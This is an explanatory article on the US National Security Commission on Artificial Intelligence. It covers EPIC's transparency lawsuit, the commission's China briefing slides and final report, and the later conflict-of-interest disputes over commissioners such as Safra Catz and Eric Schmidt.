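In April 2020 EPIC announced that it had obtained an "internal report" on China that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI, meaning a use so valuable that it drives the spread of a technology. The phrase comes from NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a slide presentation for the May plenary meeting.

In context, the phrase describes China. According to the slide, Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime and Yitu earned most of their early revenue from government security contracts. Those contracts covered the fixed cost of developing the software, so the companies could sell it cheaply for other uses, such as entry to office buildings. Another slide lists the steps by which China's scoring of citizens could become "draconian", and a third argues for US-Chinese cooperation on AI. The surveillance slides do not recommend that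 the United States copy the Chinese system.

The presentation is also slanted. It treats state support as one of China's main advantages and describes American medical AI as "mired" in privacy and safety rules. It sets Chinese executives' pride in working with their government against the controversy over Silicon Valley's sales to Washington. A commissioner could easily have concluded that the US government should buy more AI from American companies, which would have served the interests of several people present.

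EPIC mentioned that the report was about China, but it set the phrase against the "draconian" warning in a way that made it sound like an endorsement. *Here's how China has made mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI*, a blog post from Private Internet Access, which sells privacy software, more fairly read the phrase as a description of China and asked whether the United States would follow.

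"Internal" was probably wrong as well. The commission's cover letter attributed the documents to outside sources, and someone seems to have adapted the slides from ones first made for Google. They warn of competitors that do not look like "other search engines" and of services "that never touch Google", and they refer to further material through "go/" links, a format that Google employees use internally. If the slides were first made for Google, the commissioners received one company's view of its Chinese rivals as a general briefing on China, which matters more to the dispute over industry influence than the phrase EPIC picked out.

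### Public meetings and the final report

The commission held a series of public meetings after the June 2020 ruling and approved its final report on 1 March 2021. EPIC's lawyers, quoted by Bloomberg Law, took credit for opening "key meetings". That wording is fair, because FACA lets committees close sessions on classified matters, and its regulations generally exempt working groups that report only to the full committee. Visits like those Catz's group made to the geospatial agency and the Pentagon could therefore have stayed private even after the ruling. The public could follow the full commission as it considered its recommendations, but much of the earlier research and drafting took place in private.

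EPIC received the first batch of Catz's emails more than a year after she wrote them. It received the second batch on a Friday, three days before the commission approved its report.

In its comments, EPIC had asked the commission to press Congress for "express, binding limits" on the use of AI, warning that the technology would otherwise outpace any attempt to regulate it. By EPIC's own account, the final report partly met its requests. The commission recommended mandatory risk and impact assessments for government AI, an independent auditor, stronger privacy notices and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. It also recommended a task force to consider legal restrictions, but it proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. Leaving restrictions to a task force comes close to the delay EPIC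 had warned against when it told the commission not to "kick the can down the road".

The lawsuit made the commission's work more visible, but there is no good evidence that it changed the commission's advice. The final report did move toward EPIC's demands on algorithmic bias and transparency, which the interim report of November 2019 had not endorsed, although the staff knew of them. It did not give way on binding limits, the point EPIC pressed hardest. The commission had already started a project on the responsible use of AI by May 2019, months before EPIC sued, with two outside ethicists as advisers. It then had well over a year to develop its views, and might have reached the same ones in private. Comparing drafts from before and after the June 2020 ruling might show whether openness made a difference, but the commission withheld drafts under Exemption 5.

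According to EPIC (2021), the July 2021 settlement resolved the group's claim to attorney's fees, which FOIA allows a court to award to a requester who has substantially prevailed. EPIC did not announce the sum or mention any further records or commitments from the commission, which had three months left to operate.

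## The dispute over conflicts of interest, 2021–2026

The commission closed on 1 October 2021, three months after EPIC settled its lawsuit. By then critics had turned from the commission's secrecy to its advice. They argued that companies selling computing had advised their largest customer to buy more of it, that the commission had turned this advice into draft legislation, and that Congress had passed some of it.

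Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, made the charge most sharply in Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). She called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose work could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Whittaker had worked at Google, where she helped organize protests against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon.

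### Advice to buy more

The commission advised the government to spend far more on AI, but much of the money was not meant for the commissioners' companies. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the detailed plan behind chapter 11 of the final report, set its largest research target for non-defense work, with federal spending doubling every year from a baseline of $1 billion to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the commission also wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025.

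Much of the civilian money would have gone to universities, fellowships and government laboratories. The commission worried that companies were drawing professors and graduate students away from academic research, and it wanted public funding to slow that loss. Cloud companies would still have gained by selling computing to the researchers.

They stood to gain more directly from a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students access to computing power and data. The commission preferred to use private companies' technology because a government-run data center would be expensive to start. But it asked for only $30 million a year at first, about 0.1 percent of the $32 billion target. A White House-led task force later proposed $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource*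 (2023). That is about 14 times as much per year, so the commission's initial request understated what the resource might cost.

The military recommendations fit the critics' argument best. The commission wanted the Pentagon to build an internal AI platform that drew computing and storage from "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and to automate administrative work with commercial AI. It also recommended that the federal office promoting AI across the civilian agencies look first at products already on the market.

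Other advice went against the interests of the largest suppliers. The commission warned that a lack of competition could put American technological leadership at risk, and it wanted the Pentagon to quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology companies over five years. Those contracts would have helped venture investors such as Schmidt and Louie more than Oracle or Amazon.

### From draft to law

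NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists appendices that include draft legislative language and a table of recommended funding. Congress had asked for recommendations, and bill text is a practical way to deliver them, but it also gives the drafters influence over details that lawmakers may never reconsider.

The commissioners had been working on legislation well before then. In September 2020, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told a House subcommittee in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2020) that the commission had already made more than 80 recommendations. They praised the provisions of pending defense bills that matched their advice and asked for changes to others, such as adding intelligence officials to a proposed Pentagon committee on emerging technology.

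Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense act it approved in December 2020, by the commission's own count. One required the Pentagon to use an existing exchange program to bring in AI staff from technology companies. Another had the director of the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office that promoted military use of AI, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. A third set up the task force on the research resource. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) put the total at more than 190 laws in 2021 alone, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year.

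Congress provided roughly $3.3 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the commission's $16 billion goal for that year, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

The commission supported expensive subsidies for American chipmaking, which Congress funded in 2022. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argued that Schmidt had played a major part in shaping the law and that his investments could benefit from it. But lawmakers had already introduced the chip bill when the commission endorsed it, and the manufacturing subsidies went to chipmakers, not cloud companies.

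The critics are therefore right that the commission gave advice that suited its members' companies and that some of it became law. The evidence does not show what the companies earned from the advice. Whittaker said only that the work "potentially" brought in hundreds of millions, and no one appears to have traced a particular sale to a recommendation.

### The 2022 cloud contract

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the contract that replaced JEDI, closely resembles a "pool of vetted cloud companies" because several approved suppliers share the work. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. An executive from each of the four companies had served on the commission.

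There is no known evidence that the commission influenced the award. The Pentagon had other reasons to use several suppliers. JEDI, its single-supplier plan, had been in court for years, and when the Pentagon cancelled it, it said that its needs had changed. The four winners were also among the few American companies able to run a cloud on that scale, so they would probably have won without any advice from the commission.

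### What the ethics rules allowed

Outsiders who advise the government usually serve as special government employees, a category for people who work no more than 130 days in a year. Warren (2022) wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin that the Pentagon puts all its advisory committee members in this category. Such advisers usually file confidential financial disclosure forms, which go to ethics officials but not to the public. EPIC obtained the commissioners' forms through its lawsuit, but with the details blacked out.

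The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, also applies to special government employees. It bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their employer. Giving advice counts as taking part. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

Much depends on the term "particular matter", which covers contracts and policies aimed at an identifiable group, such as one industry, but not broad policy that affects a large and varied range of people.

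A regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2640.203(g), relaxes the rule for special government employees on FACA committees. They may advise on a matter of general applicability, meaning one that affects a whole class and not named parties, as long as it affects their employer only as a member of that class. But the exemption covers only the interest that comes from having the job, not stock in the employer. A separate exemption covers shareholdings of up to $25,000 in any one affected company, but Catz, as chief executive of Oracle, held far more than that in Oracle stock.

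The table applies these rules to three subjects that could have come before her.

| Subject | How the rules treat it | Could Catz take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Total federal spending on AI research | Broad policy, so not a particular matter | Yes |
| Having the Pentagon use a pool of vetted cloud companies | Probably a particular matter of general applicability | Her job was no obstacle, but her stock was, unless she had a waiver |
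| The JEDI award, or a requirement written around Oracle's products | A particular matter focused on specific companies | No, unless she had a waiver, which would have been very hard to justify |

An official can grant an adviser on a FACA committee a waiver by certifying in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. It is not publicly known whether Catz had one. The commission could also have argued that its advice was too far removed from any purchase to have a "direct and predictable" effect, since Congress or the Pentagon would first have to act on it.

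In EPIC's lawsuit, the government maintained until June 2020 that the commission was not a FACA committee, but both the exemption and this kind of waiver are available only to members of such committees. If the government had won, the commissioners would have had less protection under the ethics rules.

At least two commissioners, Moore and Horvitz, abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts, according to VentureBeat. Those chapters dealt with the technical foundations of future defense and with AI innovation, and included much of the advice on buying commercial technology. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that Horvitz said he wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Neither outlet mentioned an abstention by Catz or Jassy, whose companies had much the same interest in those chapters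 as Google and Microsoft did. The difference is hard to explain unless Catz and Jassy had waivers or stepped aside without the press noticing.

### Fair balance

The ethics rules apply to each adviser individually, while FACA's requirement of "fairly balanced" membership applies to the whole committee. That requirement is a weak constraint on a committee that Congress creates, because FACA tells lawmakers to write it into the law creating the committee, and a court can hardly order them to do so. Splitting the appointments among 14 officials weakened the requirement further.

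Courts also disagree about how far they can enforce the requirement. When Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the membership of a federal food safety committee in 1989, one D.C. Circuit judge thought the law gave courts no usable standard, another found the committee balanced enough, and the third would have ruled for the challengers. Appeals courts elsewhere have since split on the question. Challenges can still succeed in extreme cases. In October 2020 a judge in McFadden's court ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The AI commission, whose members included a university president, a NASA scientist and a former communications regulator, would have been much harder to challenge.

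### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, without the public knowing. One was Beacon, which used AI to manage freight. Schmidt had told the government about that investment, but no one had publicly connected it to his advisory work. CNBC said nothing indicated he had broken the rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them. A year earlier a spokesperson had told Wired that Pentagon lawyers reviewed his ethics paperwork.

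Warren raised the matter in her letter of 13 December 2022, drawing on CNBC's report and one by the technology news site Protocol. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, and that the commission's recommendations could direct money to those companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while he was chairman. It had also backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million in contracts. That sum was a limit shared by many companies on the same program, so it gives little indication of what Rebellion earned.

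She called this "a clear conflict of interest". In the everyday sense it was, since Schmidt was urging the government to spend more on an industry in which he was a large investor. That does not necessarily mean it broke the law. The criminal statute does not cover broad policy such as a call for more research spending, and Warren did not identify a contract that Schmidt had advised on as chairman. The advice to quadruple contracts with early-stage companies was closer to what the statute covers, because it favored a narrower group that included companies he had backed, though start-ups are still a large and varied class.

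The strongest part of the letter was its list of ten questions, with answers due by 17 January 2023. Warren asked whether any commissioner had received a waiver, whether the Pentagon had asked anyone to sell investments, and whether it had known about Beacon. Answers would have settled much of the dispute, for Catz as well as Schmidt, but no reply appears to have become public. Her office mentioned the letter again in a July 2023 press release without reporting an answer. In September 2023 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) published her letter to another Pentagon official, which again raised Schmidt's use of "connections" from the commission. That letter quoted a Pentagon reply, but the reply concerned a different office.

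Some of Schmidt's investments were at odds with the commission's advice, which was meant to help the United States stay ahead of China's AI industry. In 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into an investment with ties to that industry, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. This looks bad for a chairman who warned about China, but it does not suggest that he shaped the advice to raise the value of his holdings.

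### The defenders' case

Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, told Wired that lawmakers and agencies had appointed the commissioners, most of whom came from outside the technology industry, and that the commission had consulted "hundreds" of companies and academics. He took Congress's adoption of its advice as a sign that the commission had done its job. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised the commission for giving the country a concrete plan. Rasser's think tank had a tie to the commission, whose vice chair, Work, had been a senior fellow there.

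The defenders' best argument is that the commission needed industry's expertise. In 2019 a few companies employed many of the leading AI researchers and ran most of the largest computing systems, and a commission without them might have given naive advice. Chien, the NASA scientist, said the effort needed universities, large technology companies, traditional defense contractors and small businesses. But companies can supply expertise as witnesses, and the commission heard from many such witnesses. Catz and Jassy also had votes, which the need for expertise does not explain.

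The defenders also pointed to the rivalry between the companies, which could block advice that favored Oracle or Amazon alone. But it was no obstacle to the pool of vetted cloud companies, because every large seller could expect a place in it.

Bipartisan appointment protects against party politics better than it protects against industry influence. Both parties evidently wanted technology executives on the commission, since each chose at least one. But elected officials made those choices openly, and voters could hold them responsible.

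Finally, the commission could only advise, and Congress ignored most of its spending targets, which is good evidence that lawmakers made up their own minds. But Schmidt said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion", a remark Warren quoted from CNBC, and that a similar team had done the same with classified spending. Such large claims by its chairman make it difficult to defend the commission as powerless.

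Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, supported some of the recommendations but thought that overall they favored deploying AI over constraining it. He pointed out that the commission had not called for a comprehensive privacy law or for concrete rights for people harmed by AI. EPIC's objection did not depend on anyone's motives, because executives who sincerely believed in their technology could have given the same advice without thinking of profit, even with disclosure and recusal.

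### Advisory bodies since

Four days after the commission expired, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group that would do similar work. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Work joined its board. Because the government neither created nor formally backed the group, the public had no right of access to its meetings and papers under FOIA or FACA.

Technology executives also have a larger share of the seats on the government's newest advisory body. In March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises him on keeping the United States ahead in both fields. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Catz and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and chairman. Other members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the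 chipmaker Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), nearly all the members were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and almost none were university scientists. The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump could add more scientists.

Oracle had one of the 15 seats on the AI commission, where three competitors were also represented, and two of the first 13 on the new council. Catz had stepped down as chief executive in September 2025 but became executive vice chair of Oracle's board, so the company's interests would still count as hers under the criminal statute. Oracle also remained on the Pentagon's cloud contract, which was due to run until 2028.

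FACA covers panels that a president creates, and members of earlier science councils served as special government employees. If the new members also have that status, Catz may discuss national AI policy but must stay out of decisions about Oracle's contracts, much as she did on the commission. The same rules apply to outsiders on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the defense secretary. However, the science council lacks the safeguard of bipartisan selection, because a single president chose all its members, whereas leaders of both parties chose most of the commission.

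The dispute also reached Jason Matheny, a former commissioner who had not come from a technology company. He became head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research group, in 2022. An April 2026 report on him alleged a conflict of interest involving nonprofit funding. The criminal statute is poorly suited to such a claim because it covers an employer's financial interests, whether the employer is a company or a nonprofit, but not the interests of a nonprofit's donors.
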